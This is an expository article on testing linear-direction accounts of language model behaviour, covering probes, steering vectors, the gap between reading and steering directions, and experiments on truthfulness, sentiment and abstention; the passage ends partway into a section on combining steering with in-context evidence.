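# Testing linear-direction accounts of language model behaviour

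## What a linear-direction account claims and what it predicts

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To compute these probabilities, the model produces long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They often propose that a concept, trait or preference corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Proposed directions include ones for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and political leaning.

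If a linear-direction account is right that some direction carries formality, then pushing the activations along that direction should make the model's letters more formal, pushing them the other way should make the letters less formal, and neither should change the spelling. Any of these predictions can turn out to be false, so someone who sees only what the model writes can test the account.

### Directions, probes and steering

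Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector and adds its output to it. In real models the vector has thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the operations.

Suppose that at some layer the activation for the last token of a letter is h = (3, 1), and someone proposes d = (0.6, 0.8) as the direction for formal tone. The vector d has length 1, so it specifies only a direction. The projection of h onto d, meaning how far h extends along d, is the dot product 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the proposal is right, a letter with a projection of 2.6 is more formal than one with a projection of 1.

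Two methods are commonly used to find such a direction. The mean-difference method averages the activations over formal texts and over informal texts, then subtracts the informal average from the formal one. With averages of (4, 3) and (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). The other method trains a linear probe, a classifier or regression that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Training adjusts the weights until the sum separates formal texts from informal ones. Both methods return a list of two numbers, but the lists may differ.

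Steering means adding a multiple of d to the activations while the model runs. A steering strength of 2 changes h from (3, 1) to (4.2, 2.6) and raises the projection from 2.6 to 4.6, while a strength of −2 lowers it to 0.6. Steering doesn't change the component of h at right angles to d, which is 1.8 along (0.8, −0.6) before and after. Strength is more useful when given as a fraction of the activation's length, because activations differ in length between layers and between models. Here h has a length of about 3.2, so a strength of 2 is about 63% of it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, says steering with mean differences is attractive because it usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and takes very little compute to run. He also reports that the effect varies considerably from one prompt to the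 next.

An experimenter tests the effect of a push by measuring the behaviour at many strengths and plotting a dose-response curve. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, and the curve flattens near those limits, so it often helps to plot log-odds instead, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the behaviour. One extra unit of log-odds raises the probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%. Any large enough disturbance changes what a model writes, so the experimenter also needs a random-direction control, which repeats the experiment with a random vector of the same size.

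### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea is older than large language models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that in the word vectors learned by a neural language model, "King – Man + Woman" came out very close to "Queen", as though one fixed offset turned male words into female ones. Using such offsets, they correctly answered almost 40% of their syntactic analogy questions. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) offered a more comprehensive test set and model designs meant to preserve such regularities. Later results were more mixed. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier,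 Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) concluded that the standard test was flawed but that several sets of word vectors did encode regularities. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" caught on in machine learning after Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers with the phrase that year and 447 in 2025. Most later work cites the formal statement by Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

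### Three claims under one name

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, observe that "linear" covers three claims in this literature: that a linear probe can read a concept off the activations, that moving the activations along a direction can change the output, and that activations are sums of such directions, each weighted by how strongly its concept is present. We can call these the reading claim, the steering claim and the sum claim. They are easy to confuse because a toy example like the formal letter seems to satisfy all three.

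A successful probe does not establish the steering claim, since the rest of the network may never use the information the probe found. Lee and colleagues describe this as the difference between forming a representation and using it. Probe accuracy measures how well a property of the input can be read from the activations, while a steering experiment tests how changing the activations affects the output.

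*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that the sum claim does not by itself imply the reading claim. In the letter example, we can add a second concept, sentence length, with the direction (1, 0). The activation (3, 1) is then 1.25 parts formality plus 2.25 parts length. But its projection onto the formality direction is 2.6, more than double the true amount, because the length direction points partly the same way and the projection includes some of the length component. The weights (0, 1.25) recover the correct value of 1.25. They are at right angles to the length direction and about 37 degrees from the formality direction.

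With two concepts in two dimensions, suitable weights exist unless the directions are parallel. A language model presumably has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, and reading them linearly then takes more dimensions than reading them nonlinearly. Suppose there are m concepts, of which at most k are present in any one text. If the decoder may be nonlinear, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions suffice. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need a number of dimensions that grows roughly with the square of k. This still leaves room for exponentially many concepts, so the result does not refute the linear-direction account, but it does show that a linear probe may not be able to read every term even if the activations are sums.

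### What the algebra gives, and where it holds

Park and colleagues worked at the very end of the network, where the three claims connect most tightly. There the model computes the probability of a next word y from a context vector λ(x) and a word vector γ(y):

P(y | x) ∝ exp( λ(x) · γ(y) )

The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). If word pairs that differ only in gender all differ along one shared direction, that direction works as a probe, because the log-odds of the female word rise linearly with the dot product of λ and the direction. Adding c times a vector v to λ changes the log-odds by c × v · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). This change is linear in c, so a negative c gives the opposite shift. If v is orthogonal to the word differences for another concept, such as capitalisation, adding it does not change the log-odds of "King" against "king".

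They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For 26 of 27 concepts, word pairs aligned with the shared direction much better than random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. They then steered the model in contexts where "king" was the natural next word. After "Long live the", a strength of 0.2 on their scale made "queen" the most likely continuation, and at 0.3 "king" dropped out of the top five. Steering towards female raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change that of "King" relative to "king", as the algebra requires.

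The steering vector in that test was not simply the average difference between female and male word vectors. Training constrains only the output probabilities, which depend on the dot products between word vectors and context vectors. If we double the first entry of every word vector and halve the first entry of every context vector, these dot products and probabilities stay the same, but the angles between word differences can change. For example, the word differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but after the doubling they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not. So "formality is perpendicular to French" is not a fact about a model until someone chooses a rule for measuring angles, which mathematicians call an inner product.

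Park and colleagues chose a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are perpendicular. They estimate it by rescaling the space until the word vectors across the vocabulary are spread equally in all directions, then taking the ordinary dot product. The inner product of two word differences u and w is then uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ w, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors. In the rescaled space, the direction used to read a concept is also the one used to steer it.

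Researchers disagree about how much the resulting right angles prove. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that these angles appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and the rescaling can have the same effect. The steering result is harder to dismiss this way because it measures output, not angles.

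The more serious limitation is that the proofs cover only the last layer, whereas the experiments that Lee and colleagues survey find that probes and steering tend to work best around the middle of the network. Many layers of nonlinear computation follow a middle layer, and the proofs don't guarantee that a push there changes the output in proportion. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between the proofs and the experiments as an open problem. So for most published directions, the straight line in the log-odds is a conjecture that experiments have to confirm.

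### Making the hypothesis testable

The strong form of the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak form is that some are. Lee and colleagues, who take the distinction from Smith (2024), list several counterexamples to the strong form. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions. In some other models numbers follow a spiral, and in a recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) token positions form concentric shells. Testing the intermediate claim that nearly all features are linear would require counting the features, and nobody has a complete list of them.

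The weak form has the opposite problem, because no counterexample can refute it. If a feature fails, a defender can always reply that the claim covers only some features and that this was not one of them.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose dropping the general question and asking about one case at a time, fixing the model, the location in it, the definition of the feature, and the dataset. This makes the reading and steering claims falsifiable. The reading claim is then that some linear function of the activations predicts the feature on that dataset with an average error below a given tolerance. The steering claim is that a specified intervention produces the corresponding change in output.

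The result of a test can depend entirely on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at detecting whether a square held a black or a white stone, but 99% at detecting whether it held *my* stone or *yours*, from the point of view of the player to move. Similarly, Park and colleagues defined "gender" by pairs such as "king" and "queen", while a study of the Claude 3 Sonnet model looked for gender bias in sentences about nurses, so one result does not carry over to the other just because the label is the same. Results can differ even between two relations of the same grammatical form. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear map took countries to their capitals, but no such map took companies to their chief executives, apparently because those pairs occur together less often in training text. Defining features this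 carefully narrows the claims that a test can support. If a formality direction passes its tests on business letters in one model, that is very little evidence about chat in another.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that the four items also leave open which representations count as the same. If stretching the space in any way only redescribes it, as in the doubling example, then it is meaningful to say that two offsets are parallel but not that two directions are perpendicular. If only rotations and uniform changes of scale count as redescription, angles are meaningful too. Steering strength is a length, so it is meaningful only if the scale is also fixed. Each choice gives a different hypothesis, so the paper concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims.

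Yao and colleagues' main example is the work of Arditi and colleagues (2024) on refusal. Arditi's group added a mean difference to the activations at its full length and, in a separate experiment, removed the activations' component along it. Both interventions worked, and together they served as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results, but object that the vector's length affects the result of adding it and not the result of removing the component, so the experiments support claims about different mathematical objects. A similar confusion affects probes and steering vectors. A computer stores both as lists with the same number of entries, but they transform in opposite ways when the space stretches.

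Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, because it has one particular set of coordinates. But they argue that a researcher who wants to conclude anything more general must show the same geometry across several training runs.

Measuring behaviour avoids much of the difficulty, because the model produces exactly the same text if one redescribes the activations, the steering vector and the later layers consistently. The unit of steering strength is still arbitrary, and published practice varies. Yao and colleagues cite one steering method that equalises the lengths of vectors across behaviours but not across layers, and another that does not equalise them at all.

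### Six predictions

Suppose a researcher has fixed the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and puts forward a direction. Several things should then follow.

The projection should predict behaviour on prompts that were not used to find the direction. If it doesn't, the direction may reflect some quirk of the original prompts, such as their length or topic. Passing this test shows that the direction correlates with the behaviour, but not that it causes the behaviour.

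Adding and subtracting the direction should move behaviour in opposite ways, a property called sign symmetry. The two shifts should also be equal in size when measured in log-odds, but they need not be in raw counts. A model that shows a trait once in a thousand answers can hardly show it less often, so the test needs token probabilities or a behaviour that has room to become both more and less frequent. Reversing the direction is a good way to rule out the possibility that any small disturbance would have had the same effect, because a generic effect would not depend on the sign. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), weak steering towards certain concepts raised the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2-2B-it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For some of those concepts, reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The result is also evidence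 against the idea that steering affects only the intended behaviour, since none of these directions was supposed to be about exam performance.

Log-odds should rise linearly with the strength of the push, but only up to a point. A very large push moves the activations so far that the model's ordinary computations are no longer meaningful, so a fair version of the prediction has to specify the range of strengths it covers.

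A prompt can also shift behaviour, for instance by showing the model examples of a trait. The linear account predicts that the effect of a given push adds to the effect of the examples. Bigelow and colleagues derive both the straight line and this addition from the linear account, and find both in Llama-3.1-8B over a moderate range of strengths.

The direction should keep its meaning when the question stays the same but its framing changes. The framing is the wording, role or conversation around the question, and it includes the model's persona, the character it plays (by default a helpful assistant). An account may instead predict that the meaning shifts, but the prediction has to include when it shifts and which way. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found directions for factuality that reversed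 after a few turns.

Finally, other behaviours should not change. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "causal selectivity" to mean that adding any multiple of one attribute's direction leaves the probabilities of the other attributes unchanged. Changes in anything other than the target are side effects. The random-direction control matters more for measuring them than for any other measurement here, because a large enough push in any direction makes a model worse at most things.

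| Prediction | What it rests on | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Projection predicts behaviour on new prompts | The reading claim, plus a link from the concept to the behaviour | On fresh prompts, the projection forecasts behaviour no better than a projection onto a random direction |
| 2. Sign symmetry | The steering claim | Both signs move the behaviour the same way, or one sign does nothing although the log-odds had room to move |
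| 3. Log-odds are linear in steering strength | The steering claim, with a concept that is linear in the log-odds | The dose-response curve bends, flattens or turns back within the stated range of strengths |
| 4. Effects of steering and prompt evidence add | The sum claim, with prompt and steering acting on the same quantity | The same push shifts the log-odds by a different amount when the prompt holds more or fewer examples |
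| 5. The direction keeps its meaning under reframing, or shifts as the account specifies | A direction that is fixed across contexts, or a stated rule for how it changes | After a change of wording, role or conversation, the same push or projection goes with a different behaviour, and the account gave no reason to expect it |
| 6. Other behaviours stay put | Independence of the target concept from the others | Unrelated traits or abilities change by more than they do under a random push of the same size |

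## Reading a concept and steering it can need different directions

Researchers often reuse a probe's weights as a steering vector. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) saw two natural vectors for steering a model towards truthful answers. One was the probe's weight vector, which is perpendicular to its decision boundary, and the other was the mean difference between the model's activations on true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023) later reported in *The Geometry of Truth* that the mean difference identified truth directions better than other linear probes did. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) then found that, of the probe directions it tested, the mean difference had the most influence on the output.

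*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives one reason to prefer the mean difference. If a concept always shifts the activation by the same vector, then averaging the differences between matched pairs of texts recovers that vector exactly. But in the paper's example, a classifier also finds roughly the right direction, and its vector is only too short, so the example doesn't explain why an accurate probe would steer badly. To explain that, we need to look at how activations vary within each class.

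### Why the best probe tilts away from the mean difference

Suppose the mean activations for formal and informal texts differ by Δμ = (3, 1). Within each class, the two entries of the activation are uncorrelated and have variances 9 and 1. The means differ more on the first entry, but its standard deviation is also larger (3 rather than 1), so the classes are one standard deviation apart on each entry.

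If we measure each entry in units of its own standard deviation, the mean difference becomes (1, 1) and each class becomes a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The direction that best separates two such clouds runs from one average to the other, and the averages are √2, or about 1.41, standard deviations apart along it. The score along that direction is h₁/3 + h₂, so the probe in the original coordinates is (1/3, 1). If we read along the original mean difference instead, the score is 3h₁ + h₂. The class averages of this score differ by 10 and its standard deviation is √82, or about 9.06, so the separation is 1.10 standard deviations. If the classes are bell-shaped, the probe's score ranks a random formal text above a random informal one 84% of the time, compared with 78% for the mean-difference score.

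The same argument works in any number of dimensions. Let Σ_W be the covariance matrix of the activations within a class, averaged over the two classes. The squared separation along a direction w is

(w · Δμ)² / (wᵀ Σ_W w)

and the direction that maximises it is

w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

This is the Fisher discriminant, which gives less weight to entries that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. Logistic regression probes approach the same direction as the amount of training data grows, if the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix.

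Steering has no such reason to avoid the noisy entry. Suppose that behaviour responds only to movement along the line between the two averages. The cosine between (1/3, 1) and (3, 1) is 0.6, so a push along the discriminant changes the behaviour 60% as much as an equally long push along the mean difference. This first-order argument may be wrong for a given model, because the later layers may also respond to movement in other directions.

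A probe can put weight on something that has no connection to the concept. A brain-imaging paper, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, gives an example. One measurement equals the signal minus some noise, and a second measurement is the noise alone. Adding them recovers the signal, so the best decoder weights both equally, although the second contains no signal. Changing the second measurement would change the decoder's output but not the signal.

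Haufe and colleagues, who made this argument for neuroimaging in 2014, also showed that multiplying a decoder's weights by the covariance of the data recovers the pattern that the signal produces. In our example, with equally many texts in each class, the covariance over all texts has the rows (11.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25). Multiplying it by the probe's weights, (1/3, 1), gives (4.5, 1.5), which points in the same direction as the mean difference, (3, 1). So the probe is a way to read the same concept whose effect on the activations is described by the mean difference.

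If the spread within each class is the same in every direction, the reading and steering directions are the same. To study one through the other, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) relies on the two being nearly parallel. Whether they are nearly parallel in a real model is an empirical question.

### A path between the two directions

Earlier comparisons mostly set one trained probe against the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked at the directions in between as well. They had a practical reason to start there, since the covariance matrix of a language model's activations has thousands of rows and they had fewer examples than that, which leaves the matrix without an inverse. Adding a constant λ to every variance repairs this:

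w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and w_λ points nearly along the mean difference, Δμ. As λ shrinks, the direction moves towards the discriminant. With too few examples, it instead approaches the part of Δμ that lies outside all the variation seen within the classes. Activations are much larger in some models than in others, so Sadeghi and Becker state λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

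In the two-entry example, τ is 5. Setting λ = τ gives (3/14, 1/6), which points along (9, 7). This direction separates the classes by 1.22 standard deviations and has a cosine of 0.94 with the mean difference. It keeps part of the discriminant's advantage in reading and recovers most of the steering effect that the discriminant loses.

### Comparing directions at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested the path in three instruction-tuned models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model. They used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They computed 14 directions for each model and concept on half of the data and evaluated them on the other half.

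They judged a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it. They judged steering on TruthfulQA by how much it changed the log-likelihood margin between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, they appended "Overall, the experience was" to the opening of a review and measured the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words.

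At equal strength, a direction could win simply because it disturbs the model more. They therefore compared all directions at the same side effect on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without steering, p₀, and with it, p₁:

K = average over sentences of Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p₁)

K is zero when steering leaves the predictions on neutral text unchanged. The budget for each model and concept was the K produced by steering with the mean difference at a strength of 10% of the activation's length. Gemma's activations are around a thousand times longer, so its strength was set at 1%. The budgets ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats, a very small disturbance. A direction that disturbs neutral text less can be applied more strongly until it reaches the same K. Matching K on neutral text doesn't guarantee equal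 disruption on the questions and reviews.

They also fixed the decision rule before running the experiments. For each curve, the directions within one standard error of the best one form a plateau. The claim that steering favours directions nearer the mean difference holds if the steering plateau lies further towards the mean difference than the probing plateau, even if the two overlap.

The claim held in all six combinations of model and concept. Probing was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was best between 10τ and 316τ. When the measurements were repeated at ten depths in each model, with a coarser set of directions, the claim held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. In 55 of the 59, the plateaus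 didn't overlap.

The gap varies by concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ changed the answer margin 21–64% as much as the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. An intermediate direction, chosen on one part of the held-out data and tested on another, steered sentiment 27–56% better.

The sentiment advantage depended on which text was used to compute the directions. The probe's input was up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ then steered only 22–54% as strongly as the mean difference, much as it had for truthfulness. The best probe and the best steering direction still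 differed in all six cases after this change. They also differed when the activation was rotated towards the direction instead of adding the direction to it, in the four cases where rotation could reach the budget. This is good evidence that the two optima differ, but weak evidence about exactly where the steering optimum lies.

The evidence on reading is mixed. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, AxBench, in which mean differences detected concepts best on the Gemma-2 models. AxBench scores a text by its highest-scoring token, whereas Sadeghi and Becker read only the last token. Their directions detected concepts less well when they switched to the AxBench rule. The results are therefore hard to compare directly, but they suggest that the mean difference is not always the worse direction for reading a concept.

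### Predicting the steering curve from angles

If only the component of a push along Δμ changes behaviour, the cosine should predict how strongly each direction steers. The prediction also has to allow for the budget. Let a_λ be the strength at which w_λ reaches the permitted side effect, and a_Δμ the strength at which the mean difference does. Then

effect of w_λ / effect of Δμ ≈ (a_λ / a_Δμ) × cos(w_λ, Δμ)

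A direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with the mean difference and can be pushed 1.3 times as hard should steer about 39% as strongly (0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39). At the probe end of the real paths, the cosines were 0.25–0.46 and the budget allowed a push 1.3–1.5 times as hard. The formula uses only one steering measurement, the effect of the mean difference.

Across the 14 directions, the predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, and the prediction located the steering plateau in all six cases. High correlations are partly to be expected because both curves rise from low values at the probe end, so comparing the values themselves is a harder test. Each cell below gives the predicted and then the measured effect relative to the mean difference.

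| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 1.11 / 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 1.07 | 0.58 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.93 / 1.21 | 1.12 / 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 1.42 | 1.19 / 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.27 | 0.86 / 1.16 |

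For truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, the prediction is nearly exact from 10τ onwards. For sentiment in the same models, the prediction is too low, so part of the push at right angles to Δμ must also have changed the sentiment. In Gemma, the prediction is too low everywhere. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's mean difference that is useful neither for reading the concept nor for steering it, and that lowers the cosine between Δμ and every other direction.

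Gemma's mean difference is a very poor probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, where 0.5 is chance, but it still steers the model. This is a problem for the first of the six predictions, because a direction can predict behaviour poorly and still control it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a related case with function vectors, which carry the instruction for a task. They could steer a model to the right answer even where the usual method of reading the answer from its activations failed. The formula also needs at least one steering run, whereas *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tries to forecast steerability without one.

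### Carrying a direction into another model

Researchers also have to convert probes and steering vectors differently when moving them between models. Suppose model B has the same activations as model A in the two-entry example, except that the first entry is twice as large. The steering vector (3, 1) in A becomes (6, 1) in B. The probe's score h₁/3 + h₂ should stay the same for the same text, so its weights have to become (1/6, 1). The steering vector's first entry doubles and the probe's halves. Yao and colleagues pointed out this opposite behaviour under stretching.

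The correspondence between real models is only approximate. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between each pair of their three models on 12,800 neutral texts, with no examples of the concepts. If M maps model A's activations to model B's, a steering vector δ for A becomes Mδ in B. Transferring a probe w from A to B requires the map N from B to A. Since A's activation h_A is roughly N h_B plus a constant, the probe's score w · h_A is roughly (Nᵀw) · h_B plus a constant, so the transferred probe is Nᵀw.

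Testing two concepts on each of the six ordered pairs of three models gives twelve comparisons. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean difference, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Probes transferred into Gemma with the steering rule, which is the wrong rule for probes, fell to between −10% and 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe.

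The evidence that models agree more about how to read a concept than about how to change it is only suggestive. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the categories Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. AUROC also has a ceiling, which makes a transferred probe look better than it is. On a scale without a ceiling, the probe came out ahead in nine comparisons instead of eleven. The maps fitted the concept texts much less well than neutral text, so they may cause some of the steering loss. All twelve comparisons share the same three models, so an oddity in Gemma affects eight of them.

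### Steering towards "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker tried to make models abstain when they would otherwise answer wrongly. They took 4,000 factual questions from PopQA and collected six answers to each, a main answer from ordinary decoding and five random samples, with "I don't know" allowed. If none of the six was correct and the main answer was wrong rather than "I don't know", they called the error uncertain when at most two of the samples repeated it, and confident when at least four did. The steering vector was the mean difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one.

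| Rise in abstention, percentage points | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction at the same side effect | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The random direction also moved uncertain errors more than confident ones, and by a wide margin when the push was stronger, so uncertain answers seem to change under almost any disturbance. The mean difference produced far more abstentions than the random direction for the same side effect, but it did not retrieve missing facts. Among wrong answers where a correct one had appeared in the samples, it corrected 11%, 3% and 3% in the three models, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for the random direction. Those groups contained only 33 to 71 questions.

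The probe and the steering direction differed little in effect for the concept "unknown". Steering with the probe produced clearly fewer abstentions only in LLaMA, where it raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32 points, compared with 44 for the steering direction. In Qwen and Gemma, the two directions had about the same effect. The best probe for "unknown" lay at 3τ to 32τ, closer to the mean difference than the best probe for truthfulness, so the two vectors could differ less. The label was also unusual because the model had already abstained on most of the questions without a correct answer.

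Sadeghi and Becker also combined the two vectors, using the probe to decide which questions to steer and the mean difference to steer them. They had required the combination to keep at least 80% of the gain in abstentions on uncertain errors while losing no more than half as many correct answers as steering every question, and it met this requirement only in Qwen. They also compared it with steering every question more gently, so that both methods lost the same number of correct answers. The combination then increased abstentions on uncertain errors more in all three models, by 25 points against 12 in Qwen but only 17 against 15 in Gemma.

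### What a failed steering test can refute

The vector that reads a concept best may not be the one that steers it. When a probe reads a concept accurately but steering with its weights has no effect, a common conclusion is that the model doesn't use the concept or doesn't represent it linearly. If reading and steering need different vectors, the result shows only that the probe's vector doesn't steer the model.

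All of Sadeghi and Becker's directions come from a formula, and they say that their results need not hold for trained probes. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, trained probes for 50 concepts in four models and measured each direction's capacity, which is how sensitive the output is to a small movement along it. Mean differences had 26.4% more capacity than the trained probes. When Shafran and Geva restricted training to the 128 directions with the highest capacity, the median steering score rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The unrestricted probes had apparently placed weight on directions that helped detection a little and hardly affected the output.

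*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that irrelevant, low-variance directions can dominate a probe fitted by ordinary least squares. Such a probe gives each principal direction of the activations a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant direction has some covariance with the target by chance. With 8,000 examples and a target of variance 1, an irrelevant direction with a standard deviation of 1 typically gets a weight of about 0.011, while one with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets about 1.1. Ridge regression adds a penalty that keeps the divisor from getting too small, which greatly reduces the weight on the low-variance direction. For a target with two values, increasing the penalty moves the probe from the discriminant towards the mean difference, as before.

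Emneby and colleagues tried a least-squares probe and a ridge probe on Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 people born in the twentieth century and prompts that ended "was born in 19". They replaced one person's component along the probe direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the second person's. Without any intervention, the mean squared error against the second person's decade was 13.7. The least-squares probe left this error unchanged, although it had fitted the birth years best. The ridge probe reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction optimised for the intervention itself. Earlier work had already shown that this model has a direction for birth year that works for steering, so the least-squares probe had failed to find it. The 7.1 probably somewhat overstates how well the ridge probe steers, since they chose its penalty by steering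 performance on the same data.

If the researchers had tested only the least-squares probe, they might have reported that Llama-2 encodes birth years without using them. Readers of a published null result should therefore check which directions the experiment tested. This applies, for example, to the null result in *Representation Without Control* (2026) on the realization effect, a pattern in how people take risks after losses.

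A null result is more convincing when several reasonable choices of direction all fail. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways to steer a model towards correct answers, including the probe's weights, the mean difference and three trained adapters. The author first confirmed that the intervention affected the output and that its effect grew with strength. Outputs changed, but never towards correct answers. The evaluations were small, but after seven attempts it is much harder to blame the failure on an unlucky choice of probe.

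If defenders of a linear account can keep proposing new directions indefinitely, their claim becomes as hard to refute as the weak form of the hypothesis. In a fair test, researchers would choose the candidate directions beforehand, perhaps the mean difference and a few directions between it and the discriminant, and estimate them from the kind of text they plan to steer. They would then compare the candidates with random directions, at steering strengths that cause equal side effects. If every candidate fails, that is evidence against the steering claim for that concept, layer and dataset.

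## Predicting behaviour from steering strength and examples in the prompt

If a direction steers a model, the linear account also predicts how much a given steering strength will change the behaviour and how steering will combine with the prompt's contents. Bigelow and colleagues put both predictions into one formula with four adjustable parameters. A March 2026 version of their paper compares the formula with several models' answers at hundreds of combinations of steering strength and prompt length.

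### From a linear readout to an S-shaped curve

Suppose a model can answer questions either as its usual self or as some other persona, c, and that a logistic readout of the activation h gives the probability of c:

p(c | h) = σ(w · h + k), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns log-odds into a probability, so the log-odds of c are w · h + k. Steering with strength m along a direction d changes them to

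w · h + k + m (w · d)

The last term is m times w · d, a number we call a. It depends on the readout and the direction but not on the prompt, so each unit of steering changes the log-odds by a for every prompt. As m increases, the probability follows an S-shaped curve. The curve is steepest where the probability is 50%, and its slope there is a/4.

Bigelow and colleagues reach this result by assuming that activations are sums of nearly perpendicular concept directions. The readout weights w then line up with d, and a is proportional to the squared length of d. If the readout and steering directions differ, the derivation still holds as long as w · d isn't zero, but the length of d no longer determines a, so they estimate a from behaviour instead. Their stronger assumption is that the later layers respond to one weighted sum of the activation, with the same weights for every prompt.

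### Adding evidence from the prompt

When a model picks up a persona from examples in its prompt, such as questions that someone has already answered in character, researchers call this in-context learning. Bigelow and colleagues describe it with Bayes' rule, which splits the log-odds of c after reading a prompt x into two parts:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

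Here c′ stands for everything other than c. We write b for the prior log-odds, log [p(c) / p(c′)], which give the model's leaning before any examples. The rest is the evidence from the prompt.

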